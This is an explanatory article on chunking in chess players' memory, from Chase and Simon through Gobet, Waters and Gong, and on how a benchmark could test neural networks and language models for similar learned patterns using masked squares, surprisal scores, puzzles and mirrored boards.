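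Vicente and Wang pointed out that ordinary shuffling moves the pieces but doesn't change which pieces are on the board. A shuffled position still has one king of each colour, at most eight pawns a side, and probably about as many queens and rooks as a typical master game. Strong players might benefit from knowing this, so the researchers proposed testing recall of "truly random" positions, in which chance determines both the pieces and their squares. Their hypothesis predicted no advantage for experts, while template theory predicted a small one, because a few familiar chunks would appear by chance.

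Gobet and Waters carried out this experiment with 36 players in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory* (2003). They used 25 positions of about 25 pieces each, divided equally among five types: real, shuffled, truly random, and two intermediate types with one third or two thirds of the pieces truly random. Players saw each position on a computer screen for five seconds, then rebuilt it with a mouse. Truly random positions could include three black knights, for example, and only about one in 34 would have exactly one king of each colour. The table gives the average percentage of pieces recalled.

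| Players | Real | Shuffled | Truly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 grandmasters | 83.7 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| 12 masters and experts | 61.3 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| 10 Class A and B players | 55.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| 7 Class C and D players | 40.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

The correlation between rating and recall was 0.68 for real positions, 0.36 for shuffled ones and 0.34 for truly random ones. The last figure is evidence against the constraint attunement hypothesis, but it only narrowly reaches statistical significance, and the grandmasters recalled slightly less than the masters and experts. Gobet and Waters checked several other explanations and found that the stronger players did not have better general visual memory, more skill with the mouse, more motivation or a greater tendency to guess. They couldn't rule out that strong players identify the piece symbols faster.

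They also compared the players with CHREST. They trained 16 versions of the program on about 50,000 master positions, then selected the four that best matched the four groups of players in recall of real positions. The version that matched the grandmasters had about 300,000 chunks, six times the 1973 estimate for a master, while the version that matched the masters and experts had only about 15,000. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much recall increased with 100 points on the British rating scale, roughly the difference between an average club player and a grandmaster. The players' figures allow for differences in age and visual memory.

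| Positions | CHREST | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| One third truly random | 21.6 | 11.0 |
| Two thirds truly random | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Shuffled | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Truly random | 6.1 | 5.2 |

For truly random positions, the increase of 5.2 points is about one and a quarter pieces, close to CHREST's prediction. The program was much less accurate when one third of the pieces were random. It predicted that grandmasters would recall 53.0 per cent of those positions, but they recalled 28.1 per cent. Some players said they had concentrated on a small part of the board, such as the first row, whenever a position wasn't from a real game. When Gobet and Waters restricted the program to two rows, its results came closer to the players'.

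The constraint attunement hypothesis correctly predicted that the experts' advantage would shrink as the positions lost structure, but wrongly predicted that it would disappear. Shuffled positions are therefore a useful comparison for real ones, though they don't remove every effect of chess knowledge.

### Chunks in people who do not play chess

Fernand Gobet helped develop CHREST and co-wrote both the meta-analysis and the experiment with truly random positions, so evidence from other researchers is especially valuable. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, applied the chunk measures to people who could not have learned any chess patterns. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people of similar age and education who couldn't correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves.

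Each participant saw a position for five seconds and tried to rebuild it, five times in a row. The researchers used this repetition to find chunks without measuring pauses. Pieces counted as a chunk if a participant placed them consecutively, in any order, in both the first and second attempts. A single piece could also count as a chunk. This method suits a group aged 8 to 80, since older people may pause longer just because they are slower.

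The two methods can give different results for the same person. One participant placed six pieces together in both attempts, so the repetition method counted them as one chunk. The pause method divided them into three, because the black rook and king each took more than two seconds to place. Gong and colleagues tested both methods by using the chunks from one real position to predict how many pieces a participant would recall from another. The repetition method explained 61 per cent of the variation between participants, compared with 15 per cent for the pause method.

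The table compares the groups on real positions. Its last column gives the correlation with rating among the 25 players, allowing for age.

| Measure | Players | Non-players | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chunks | 2.74 | 1.02 | 0.29 |
| Pieces in the largest chunk | 4.56 | 2.60 | 0.60 |
| Relations between successive pieces in a chunk | 2.81 | 2.66 | 0.05 |
| Attack or defence relations only | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
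| Share of chunks recalled in a varied order | 82% | 33% | 0.24 |

The groups differed significantly on every measure except the total number of relations. Non-players also put related pieces together, although they knew nothing about chess. Across both groups, successive pieces had an average of 2.74 relations within a chunk and 1.18 across a chunk boundary, with no significant difference between the groups.

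This weakens one of Chase and Simon's main arguments. They had treated the many relations within chunks as a sign of chess knowledge, but anyone can see that two pieces are the same colour or type, or stand next to each other. Their own data suggested this, since the beginner's pattern of relations in the recall task correlated 0.95 with the master's. Groups that look like chunks therefore don't show that someone has learned the domain, and a benchmark builder who adapts the method to a neural network will need a baseline with as little exposure to the domain as these non-players had to chess.

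Some features of the chunks do reveal knowledge of chess. Players recalled larger chunks than the other participants, and twice as many of the relations within them involved attack or defence, which a person can notice only by knowing how the pieces move. Players were also more likely to change the order of the pieces in a chunk from one attempt to the next. On shuffled positions, players and the other participants did not differ significantly in the number of chunks or the size of the largest one.

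Telling stronger players from weaker ones by their chunks is harder. Only the size of the largest chunk correlated significantly with rating, and adding the other chunk measures did not significantly improve the prediction of rating. The study may have missed weaker relationships, because each participant saw only two real positions for five seconds, and the group included no masters.

### How far recall reflects playing skill

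Alexandre Linhares and Anna Freitas questioned Chase and Simon's conclusions in 2010, after finding that the relations within chunks were much the same for players of different strength. In their abstract, reproduced on Chess Programming Wiki, they call part of the original reasoning a non-sequitur and argue that chunks must contain information about meaning as well as location. Peter Lane and Gobet replied that all players use the same perceptual building blocks. In their view, strong players differ from weaker ones in the number and size of the chunks they know, so similar relations don't contradict the theory.

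Researchers also disagree about whether strong players remember the general idea of a position or particular pieces on particular squares. Linhares and Paulo Brum found in 2007 that stronger players were better at matching positions with similar strategic ideas but different pieces. Merim Bilalić and Gobet objected that the players had only done what the instructions told them. Linhares and Brum answered that novices couldn't match the positions even with the instructions. Each side may be partly right, since players can use different kinds of knowledge for different tasks, and a test that scores exact squares measures only one kind.

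A high recall score can also reflect practice at recall rather than playing skill. In the training study *In search of templates*, two people who knew almost nothing about chess practised memorising positions for 15 sessions, and their scores and chunk sizes both increased. CHREST reproduced the general pattern of improvement, though it learned more slowly and formed smaller chunks than they did.

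Gong and colleagues found that older chess players recalled smaller chunks than younger players with similar ratings, so a player may remember less from a five-second look at a position and still play just as well.

Gobet and Waters, who defend chunk theory, describe good recall of positions as a side effect of learning chunks, which players learn because the patterns suggest moves and plans. An extended version of CHREST chooses moves by recognising patterns, but it plays weakly. This shows that chunks can help select moves, but not how much of a master's strength comes from them.

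Gong and colleagues suggest a more direct way to connect memory with play. The experimenter asks a player to choose the best move in a position, then tests what the player remembers of it. De Groot used a similar method in his original studies. If chunks contribute to the choice, the pieces that matter most for the chosen move should be among those the player recalls.

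## Building a chunk test for a neural network

Recall experiments reveal chunks in people because human short-term memory is small, but a language model doesn't have this limit. If its prompt contains a chess position in FEN notation, it can copy the notation symbol by symbol, whether the position comes from a grandmaster's game or from shuffled pieces. A perfect score would therefore not be evidence of which patterns it has learned.

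In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) compared 50 people with nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. One task was to repeat increasingly long lists of digits. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of up to 20 digits perfectly. Telling the models to behave like human participants made no difference on this task. Even if it had, human-like results on a chess recall task would prove little about chunking, because a general model's training text probably describes the famous chess recall experiments, and the model could imitate their results without relying on chunks.

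No published benchmark appears to test neural networks for chunks as Chase and Simon tested people, but a tester could assemble one largely from published parts:

1. Limit what the network receives or can store, so that it can't copy the position.
2. Prepare positions that range from real to completely random.
3. Measure how well the network predicts missing pieces, and compare it with a baseline that knows only how often each piece stands on each square.
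4. Find groups of pieces that help to predict one another.
5. Check whether the network's errors follow familiar patterns.
6. Give people the same positions and compare the results piece by piece.

The frequency baseline and the method for finding groups are proposals with no direct precedent, so a tester should first try them on artificial data with known patterns.

### The closest published experiment

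Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, gave a network a limited memory and tested it on real and shuffled chess positions. Their network, a variational autoencoder, has two parts. An encoder turns the board into a code of 64 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the board from that code. In simplified form, training minimises

*L* = *D* + β*R*

where *D* is the average error in the rebuilt board and *R* is the amount of information the code keeps about the original. A larger β forces the code to keep less. The network does best if it uses the code for details that are hard to guess and lets the decoder fill in the rest from what it has learned about chess positions.

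Nagy and colleagues imitated different levels of skill by training versions of the network on 0.1 to 90 per cent of about 250,000 positions. Accuracy on real positions rose steadily with training. Accuracy on shuffled positions rose much more slowly, as it does with skill in human players. The network was given no rules and was not trained to win, so learning the statistics of positions is enough to produce this effect.

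The experiment doesn't show that the network had learned chunks, because a decoder that had learned only where each piece usually stands would also do better on real boards. Nagy and colleagues suggest that their approach extends to the groups Chase and Simon found, but they didn't test for chunk boundaries. They also added 10,000 random boards to every training set. These made up about 98 per cent of the data for the least-trained version and 4 per cent for the most-trained one, so the versions differed in the proportion of random boards as well as the amount of chess data.

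### Limiting what the network can copy

The simplest bottleneck is to hide some squares and have the network predict what is on them. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a suitable network, a masked diffusion model with 268 million parameters that learns to restore masked symbols in a written position. It was built to generate puzzles, but a tester could mask chosen squares of an existing position and record the probability the network gives to each piece. The tester should write out every empty square separately, because FEN's digits for runs of empty squares could reveal whether a hidden square is occupied.

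The network in *RePAIR* (2026) gives a probability for each of the 13 things a square can contain: six white pieces, six black pieces, or nothing. However, its training hides whole boards within a game. In the first phase, the gaps averaged about two boards, so the boards on either side would reveal most of the missing position. A tester would have to retrain the network to fill in squares on a single board.

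A general language model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so the prompt should list the visible squares first and end with the hidden one. If the provider doesn't disclose probabilities, the tester can run the prompt many times and count the answers. This test doesn't work on a network that outputs only moves, so the tester needs to examine which moves it prefers instead.

For models that read images, the tester can use blur or noise to make individual pieces hard to identify. A five-second look has no direct equivalent, because the network receives the whole image at once. The tester could increase the noise until the model identifies an isolated piece only 60 per cent of the time, then check whether familiar surroundings raise that figure. Moderate changes in image size are unlikely to be enough. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* that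 changing the size from 384 to 1,152 pixels had only a marginal effect on accuracy.

The bottleneck most like human memory is a *limited code*, as in Nagy and colleagues' network. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) imposed one on existing language models in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They kept each model's parameters fixed and searched for a single input vector, a list of numbers, that would make the model reproduce a given text with at least 99 per cent accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of random words. Fan fiction published after October 2024 gave the same limit as the books, so memorised text doesn't explain the difference.

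The vector supplied about the same amount of information for books (4,866 bits) as for random words (4,541 bits). More tokens of a book fit because the model can predict much of the text itself. In an invented chess example, a 60-bit code would hold 25 pieces at 2.4 bits each, but only 12 at 5 bits each. A tester could compare how many pieces fit for real and shuffled boards. This isn't a purely behavioural test, though, because searching for the vector requires access to the model's internal calculations.

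Wang and colleagues built a version that works through text alone. A model reads the material and stores notes in a memory with four entries. A fresh call to the model then receives only the notes and the question. This made the models' scores much more like people's on several tasks, including digit span.

A chess tester would also have to limit the length of each entry, or the model could write the whole FEN line in one. With a limit of ten words, "White has castled kingside behind three unmoved pawns" would still be enough to place five pieces. Few descriptions that short would cover as many pieces on a shuffled board. This version of the test measures both knowledge of patterns and skill at describing them, so a low score could reflect poor descriptions.

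### From real positions to random ones

If a test compares only real and shuffled positions, its result has too many possible explanations, because shuffling removes several kinds of structure at once. A tester can add intermediate conditions that remove less structure.

| Positions | Normal piece counts | Legal positions | Familiar patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| From real games | yes | yes | many |
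| From random legal games | yes | yes | few |
| Partly rearranged | yes | sometimes | some |
| Shuffled | yes | rarely | few, by chance |
| Uniformly random | rarely | rarely | few, by chance |

The random games in *Chess-World-Model* can supply the second grade. If a network predicts hidden pieces as well in these positions as in real ones, its advantage over the frequency baseline probably comes from the rules rather than from patterns in human play. In the partly rearranged grade, a program moves a set share of the pieces, such as one third. In the uniformly random grade, it picks both the pieces and their squares at random, as in Gobet and Waters's "truly random" positions. Comparing the last two grades shows how much the network relies on normal piece counts. If no white king is visible, a network can use these counts to identify a hidden white piece as the king without recognising any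 pattern.

All grades should have similar numbers of pieces. Nagy and colleagues point out that a board with most of its pieces can be easier to remember than one with only a few, because early positions still resemble the starting position. Real positions should therefore come from well into the game.

Ordinary shuffling also creates a problem for scores based on probabilities. If 12 pawns land on random squares, about 98 per cent of boards will have at least one on the first or last rank, where the rules never allow a pawn. Any predictor that has learned this rule will give such a pawn almost no probability, and a few of them can dominate the average score. The tester can avoid this by keeping pawns on the middle six ranks during shuffling. Chase and Simon's shuffles had no such restriction, so comparing the network with people would require testing people on the new boards too.

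### Scoring the hidden squares

A network that gives the correct piece a probability of 90 per cent deserves a better score than one that gives it 30 per cent, even if both rank it first. Surprisal captures this difference. If *x* is the piece on a hidden square and *v* is everything visible, then:

surprisal = −log₂ *P*(*x* | *v*)

A probability of 50 per cent gives 1 bit, 25 per cent gives 2 bits and 12.5 per cent gives 3. Lower values mean better predictions.

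The frequency baseline ignores the visible pieces. If white rooks stand on f1 in 30 per cent of the reference positions, it always gives a white rook on f1 a probability of 30 per cent, which is a surprisal of 1.74 bits. The reference positions should come from the same kind of games and the same stage of play as the test positions, but none of the test positions should be among them. The tester should also add a small number to every count, because a piece that never appears on a square in the reference positions would otherwise have zero probability there and infinite surprisal.

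The following averages are invented to show the calculation.

| Predictor | Real positions | Shuffled positions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1.2 bits | 2.9 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Frequency baseline | 1.9 bits | 2.4 bits | 0.5 bits |

Each hidden piece is 1.7 bits harder for the network to predict when the position is shuffled. For the baseline, it is 0.5 bits harder, only because the pieces stand on less usual squares. This leaves 1.2 bits of the network's gap unexplained.

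Those 1.2 bits combine two effects. On real positions, the network does 0.7 bits better than the baseline, so it is using the visible pieces to predict the hidden ones. On shuffled positions, it does 0.5 bits worse than the baseline, although it has more information. A network with chunks might do this by giving high probabilities to familiar patterns that the shuffle has broken up. But the network may also be predicting badly in general, because the whole board is out of distribution. A benchmark should therefore report all four averages as well as the difference.

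Partly rearranged positions can help separate these explanations. If the program rearranges only the left half of the board and the network's predictions get worse on the right half too, the network's difficulty isn't limited to the broken patterns. But some genuine patterns span both halves, so this check gives only a rough answer.

Another control makes the subtraction unnecessary. A program fills each square with whatever stands on that square in a real position, chosen at random separately for each square. On these *mixed boards*, every piece occupies every square about as often as in real positions, so the baseline's average score should be the same on both. A network can do better on real positions only by using relations between squares. Mixed boards may have two white kings or none, so the grades that keep normal piece counts are still needed.

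The tester should score occupied and empty squares separately. A position with 25 pieces has 39 empty squares, which would otherwise dominate the average. For occupied squares, both the network and the baseline should divide their probabilities among only the 12 kinds of piece, so that neither scores better by predicting too many pieces. Since squares on one board aren't independent, the margin of error should be based on the number of positions, not squares.

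A score in bits is easier to judge next to reference points. For a test of move choice, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares language models with random legal moves and with the engine Leela Chess Zero. A test that hides squares could use the frequency baseline as the lower point and a network trained specifically to restore hidden squares as the upper point.

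A positive result after all these controls would show that the network uses relations between pieces, but not whether it groups the pieces into chunks.

### Finding chunk boundaries

Pauses helped Chase and Simon to find boundaries in human recall, but the time a network takes to produce each symbol usually reflects its hardware and design. A tester can instead measure how much one piece helps to predict another. Let *C* be the visible part of the board, and hide two further pieces, *a* and *b*. The gain from revealing *a* is:

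gain(*a* → *b*) = surprisal of *b* given *C* − surprisal of *b* given *C* and *a*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *b* is a white rook on f1 and the network gives it a probability of 25 per cent, or 2 bits. Revealing the white king on g1 raises the probability to 50 per cent, or 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. If revealing a black pawn on a7 instead raises the probability only to 26 per cent, the gain is about 0.06 bits. The king is therefore a much better candidate than the pawn for belonging to the same chunk as the rook.

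If the network's probabilities are consistent, the gain is the same in both directions. They often aren't exactly consistent, so the tester should average the two gains. A large difference between them suggests that the measurement is unreliable.

The gain also depends on which other pieces are visible. If the pawns on f2, g2 and h2 and the rook on f1 already make a king on g1 almost certain, revealing one more piece of the group produces only a small gain, even though the pieces belong together. The tester can reduce this problem by repeating the measurement with different random sets of other pieces hidden. A board with 25 pieces has 300 pairs, so with 50 random sets for each pair and three runs of the network per set, one position requires 45,000 runs.

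The tester can then link every pair whose average gain exceeds a threshold and treat connected pieces as a group. A low threshold may put every piece on the board into one group through a chain of weak links, while a high one may leave only pairs. A useful group should still appear when the threshold changes moderately.

Group size alone is poor evidence of chunking. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) compares a method that divides stories by meaning with one that divides them at random. Both produced a similar range of chunk sizes, but the method based on meaning exactly recovered 72.75 per cent of 1,633 labelled clauses, compared with 1.75 per cent for random division. In a second set of 8,017 clauses, the figures were 60.85 and 1.90 per cent. A chess tester should likewise compare the network's groups with random groups of the same sizes, by counting how many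 of each match a list of known configurations such as castled kings and pawn chains.

Strong players could supply the list of chunks, but a network may have learned useful groups that the players don't name. *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo* (Wu, 2025) describes models that learn recurring chunks from unlabelled sequences and then divide new sequences into those chunks. A similar model trained on chess positions could provide a second list that depends less on human judgement.

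The test also needs a control network that hasn't learned chess, because people who couldn't play chess in Gong and colleagues' study still grouped pieces by colour, type and position. A tester could train a network of the same design on mixed boards, which contain no relations between squares beyond chance. If its groups matched the known configurations as often as the chess network's did, the matches would not be evidence of learned chess patterns.

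Even a good match in mutual prediction shows only that the network has learned which pieces occur together, not that it stores them as one unit. A stronger test is to have the network rebuild positions from a limited code. If it encodes a castled king and its pawns as a unit, it should tend to get all of them right or several of them wrong. If it encodes them separately, the errors should be closer to independent. The tester would have to compare pieces that are similarly hard to rebuild, since two hard pieces will often both be wrong even if the network encodes them separately.

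### Errors that follow familiar patterns

A network's mistakes can also reveal the patterns it has learned. Vo and colleagues removed or replaced one piece in the starting position of Western chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess) and asked models to count either all the pieces on the board or those of one type. A model that answers from memory of the usual position gives the wrong number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

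| Model | Western chess | Xiangqi |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4 | 36.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| o3 | 56.9 | 28.5 |
| o4-mini | 55.6 | 32.6 |

All five models scored 100 per cent on unaltered images, but they could have given the usual number of pieces from memory, so this doesn't prove they could count them. Across the whole benchmark, which also included altered animals, flags and logos, 75.7 per cent of answers to altered images matched the familiar but incorrect answer the researchers had predicted. All five models date from 2025, as do the newer GPT-5 and Grok-4, which made similar errors. The scores may not apply to current models.

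Other results suggest that familiar surroundings cause many, but not all, of the errors. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the image backgrounds, the share of familiar answers fell from 75.7 to 35.1 per cent and average accuracy rose from 17.1 per cent to a still low 38.1 per cent. The models also averaged only 22.6 per cent on xiangqi, compared with 29.9 per cent on Western chess, although xiangqi probably appears less often in their training data. Its pieces, discs marked with Chinese characters, may be harder to identify.

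A chess benchmark could test whether a model's counting errors come from poor counting or from familiar patterns. The model would count 31 pieces in two arrangements, the starting position with one piece missing and a shuffled board. If it counts the shuffled board correctly but answers 32 for the starting position, the familiar arrangement is the likely cause of the error.

Psychologists use a similar test with words. After studying "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sewing", people often remember "needle", although it wasn't on the list. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this effect, among others, in language models. Nagy and colleagues reproduced the effect with a text version of their limited-memory network, trained on excerpts from Wikipedia. The network recalled the missing word about as often as the words on the list. As they compressed the code further,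 recall of the listed words fell steadily, while recall of the missing word rose and then fell.

For chess, a tester could take a board with a castled king and its usual pawns, replace the rook on f1 with a knight, and have the network reconstruct the board from a limited code. If the network wrongly puts a rook on f1, the error matches the familiar pattern. But rooks are common on f1 in general, so the tester should make the same replacement on boards where the king and pawns stand elsewhere. If the false rook appears more often beside the castled king, the surrounding pieces have contributed to the error. The results with words suggest testing several code sizes, since a very large code will produce few such errors and a very small one may lose the pattern entirely.

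### Comparing networks and people on the same positions

A fair comparison between people and networks depends on the procedure and the participants as well as on using the same boards. In the usual digit task, an experimenter reads the digits aloud, but Wang and colleagues showed them one at a time on a screen, which is closer to what a language model receives. They took time limits from earlier studies where possible and put the tasks in a random order for each person. Forty of the 50 participants completed all ten tasks. Wang and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States online, which suits general memory tasks, but a chess study would also need people with known ratings.

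The instructions shouldn't tell people or networks which grade of position they are about to receive, because some of Gobet and Waters's players concentrated on a small part of the board when they noticed that a position wasn't real. A language model should start each position in a new conversation, so that it can't learn from earlier positions.

Wang and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores instead of only the averages. For each task, they scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the Wasserstein distance:

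*W*₁ = ∫ |*F*ₓ(*t*) − *F*ᵧ(*t*)| d*t*

Here *F*ₓ(*t*) is the share of people who scored *t* or less, and *F*ᵧ(*t*) is the share of model runs that did. Their measure of similarity is 1 − *W*₁. If every person recalled 7 digits out of a possible 20 and every model run recalled all 20, the distance would be 13/20, or 0.65, and the similarity would be 0.35.

Two groups can have identical score distributions and still remember different pieces. A network might recall 16 pieces per board, like a master, but get the isolated pieces right and the castled kings wrong. Wang and colleagues found that their four-entry memory brought scores closer to people's but did not always make the pattern of forgetting more human. A chunk benchmark should therefore compare recall of individual pieces.

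*Schema-based predictive eye movements support sequential memory encoding* provides a precedent in sequence memory. People memorised moves in a board game about forming lines. The researchers trained a model on a near-optimal program's moves, used it to estimate the probability of each move in the memory task, and related those probabilities to how accurately people recalled the moves. In chess, the tester could hide each piece in turn, record the network's surprisal for that piece, and compare it with the share of players who placed the piece correctly after a brief look. If the network and the players rely on similar patterns, players should recall low-surprisal pieces more often.

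Part of that relationship would arise because some pieces stand on very common squares. The tester should therefore check whether surprisal still predicts human recall after controlling for the frequency baseline. People also differ from one another, so the agreement between two random halves of the human group gives a rough idea of how much agreement to expect from a network.

People could also take the hidden-square test, with the visible pieces in front of them and nothing to remember. People and the network would then do the same task, and comparing people's guesses with their recall would show how much the memory limit matters. De Groot's result with an average master position suggests that guessing could explain a good deal of human recall.

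Differences in experience complicate any comparison, because a network trained on millions of fast online games may have learned patterns that a club player rarely meets. In *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, Bennett and Gobet (2025) simulated individual participants instead of an average person, using a chunking program and, for comparison, a deep-learning network. They developed a way to control for what each participant had already seen. A chess tester could apply the idea by training separate networks on games from different rating groups, then checking whether each network best predicts the recall of players from its own group.

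The chunk score should also be related to chess skill. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports that, in a study of university students new to the game, accuracy in rebuilding real positions explained 35 per cent of the differences in estimated rating. A tester could measure one network's chunk score at several stages of training to see whether it rises with playing strength. Both may rise only because the network has trained for longer, so a stronger check would compare the playing strength of networks with equal training but different chunk scores.

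## Testing patterns and concepts through move choice

To use a pattern, a player has to recognise it and know what it allows. When a castled king stands behind three unmoved pawns, an enemy rook that reaches the back rank can often give checkmate, because the king's own pawns block its escape. A network might predict the pieces in this pattern well and still miss the checkmate. A tester can check for this by asking about patterns directly, setting puzzles whose solutions depend on them, or changing a position slightly to see whether the network's move changes when it should.

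### Direct questions

The five categories of *ChessQA*, which Wen and colleagues published in October 2025, contain 50 tasks.

| Category | Questions | Typical task | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List every legal move of one piece | Chess rules program |
| Motifs | 600 | List every pin or fork on the board | Program that detects the pattern |
| Short tactics | 900 | Give the first move of a puzzle's solution | Lichess puzzle database |
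| Position judgement | 500 | Choose the engine's score from five options | Stockfish analysis |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose the comment that fits a move | Human commentary |

The motif questions test recognition most directly. In a fork, one piece attacks two or more others at once. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. For each pin, the model has to name the squares of the attacker, the pinned piece and the target. An answer counts only if the whole list is correct, so a model that finds two of three pins scores the same as one that finds none.

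The position questions test evaluative concepts. Wen and colleagues chose positions whose Stockfish scores lie within 50 centipawns of −400, −200, 0, 200 or 400, and the model picks one of these five values. For the semantic questions, they paired one true comment with three wrong ones. Some wrong comments are random, while others share chess terms with the true comment, come from positions with the same pieces, or resemble it in meaning. A model that only matches words should do worse on these similar comments.

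Wen and colleagues tested 15 models, some both with and without extended reasoning. GPT-5 with reasoning scored highest, at 79.3 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent without it. Only four of the 23 runs passed 50 per cent. GPT-5 got 97 per cent of the structural questions right but only 40 per cent of the position questions, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Short tactics had the lowest average across all runs, 17.4 per cent. The categories have different chance levels and scoring rules, so these figures can't be used to rank the concepts by difficulty.

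A model may also answer a question about a pattern incorrectly because it has the board position wrong. GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece. When Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, overall scores improved considerably. A tester should therefore ask pattern questions with and without such a list.

Models released after GPT-5 (August 2025) have mostly been tested in other ways. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports puzzle accuracy by tactical theme for several models, including Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 scored 100 per cent on one theme and 68 per cent on another. The reported percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests 25 puzzles per theme. With so few puzzles, a score of 68 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points, so most differences between themes could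 be due to chance.

A network that outputs only moves can't answer direct questions. Bhaskar and colleagues connected such a network to a language model and trained the pair to answer questions about chess concepts and explain moves. Over seven rounds of further training, the combined system's rating rose from 1782 to 2697. Its answers don't show what the chess network alone had learned, because the language model learned about chess during the same training.

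### Puzzles with one best move

A puzzle asks for the best move in a position where one move is clearly better than the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI generated 100 of them by program for a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. A program plays the first six moves of each side at random.
2. Stockfish, set to a randomly chosen playing strength, finishes the game.
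3. Full-strength Stockfish looks for positions where only one move was best and the weaker version played something else.
4. The program discards positions where the best move captures an undefended piece, or takes a more valuable piece with a less valuable one.

This yields about one puzzle for every five games. The model receives a FEN line and must output the start and end squares of its move.

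When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, the highest score was below 40 per cent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64.0 per cent, the best of 55 models listed in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Epoch released a second version in October 2026 and re-ran every model it could. It describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable.

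Epoch also gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five players. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 75 per cent, while a player rated 2265 solved half. Models scored 5.4 points lower on the players' sample than on the full set, so the players may have had slightly harder puzzles. But a score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 51 to 91 per cent, so this comparison can't establish whether the two players are better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

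### What a puzzle score mixes together

To solve a puzzle, a model has to read the board, notice a promising move, check the opponent's replies and submit a legal answer in the right format, but its score is a single percentage that doesn't separate these steps. In the first version of Epoch's benchmark, several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets without submitting a move, and these failures counted as wrong answers. The second version prompts a model to continue if its response is cut off, and asks for an immediate move if the budget runs out.

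Illegal moves can also lower a model's puzzle score. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that general language models solved more puzzles when a separate program checked their moves and returned the errors. In the same study, KinGPT, a small language model with 25 million parameters trained only on chess puzzles, solved more beginner puzzles than recent openly available models trained on broader chess material. A model can therefore score well on puzzles without having any other chess ability.

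Simple rules solve many puzzles too. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that gives checkmate if it can, otherwise makes the best capture, and otherwise gives check. The rule found the first move of 38.0 per cent of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, compared with 5.5 per cent for random legal moves. It found the first move of 26.8 per cent of the puzzles that Lichess labels as sacrifices, where the solver gives up material for a later gain. Epoch's last filtering step removes many of the positions such a rule would solve. A benchmark without such a filter should report the rule's score next to the model's.

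A model that finds the correct first move of a puzzle may still mispredict the moves that follow. The most accurate single-prediction system that Razlighi and colleagues trained found 63.9 per cent of first moves but completed only 40.5 per cent of the puzzles. An earlier version also predicted the opponent's replies. The predicted reply was the best one 51.4 per cent of the time after a correct first move, but only 28.6 per cent of the time after a wrong one. After a wrong move, the predicted reply usually made the mistake look much better than it was. Testing the predicted reply as well as the move can therefore show whether the model accounts for why the move works or fails.

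Familiarity with similar positions can also raise a score. Researchers can partly correct for this by pairing positions so that remembering the first answer either doesn't help with the second or leads to a mistake.

### Mirrored boards

In the following position, White can give checkmate in one move:

6k1/2p2ppp/8/5n2/8/2Q5/1B3PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 1

The answer is e1e8, a rook move to the back rank. Black's king on g8 can't escape past its pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and no black piece can capture the rook or block its check.

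If a tester mirrors the board from left to right, the a-file becomes the h-file and the answer becomes d1d8. If the tester swaps the colours and turns the board upside down, Black can give checkmate with e8e1. The reasoning is the same in all three positions, although the text of the answer changes. The colour swap always preserves the rules, but the mirror preserves them only when neither side can castle, because the king doesn't start in the centre of the board.

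Razlighi and colleagues made both changes to 2,000 puzzles. They tested two *image generators* trained on pictures of chessboards, one producing a single picture and the other a short video. Each marks its chosen move by colouring the piece's square blue and its destination red. Swapping the piece colours changed every model's accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Mirroring lowered accuracy by up to 4.0 points for the image generators, 5.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B (a vision-language model that takes pictures as input and answers in text), and 7.1 points for Qwen3-8B (which received FEN). This may be partly because players usually castle on the king's side, which makes mirrored positions less familiar.

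A model can be equally accurate on the original and mirrored boards but solve different puzzles in each set. If it solves 60 per cent of each, the share of puzzles it solves in both versions could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. A benchmark should also report the share of pairs in which both answers are right.

### Changing one piece

A minimal edit is a small change that alters the correct answer. In the position above, moving the black knight from f5 to g6 is enough:

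6k1/2p2ppp/6n1/8/8/2Q5/1B3PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 1

The rook can still give check on e8, but the knight can now block it by moving to f8. However, the knight no longer guards the pawn on g7, as it did from f5, so White's queen can capture that pawn with c3g7, which is checkmate. The bishop on b2 protects the queen, the queen covers f8 and h8, and Black's own pawns occupy the other squares next to the king.

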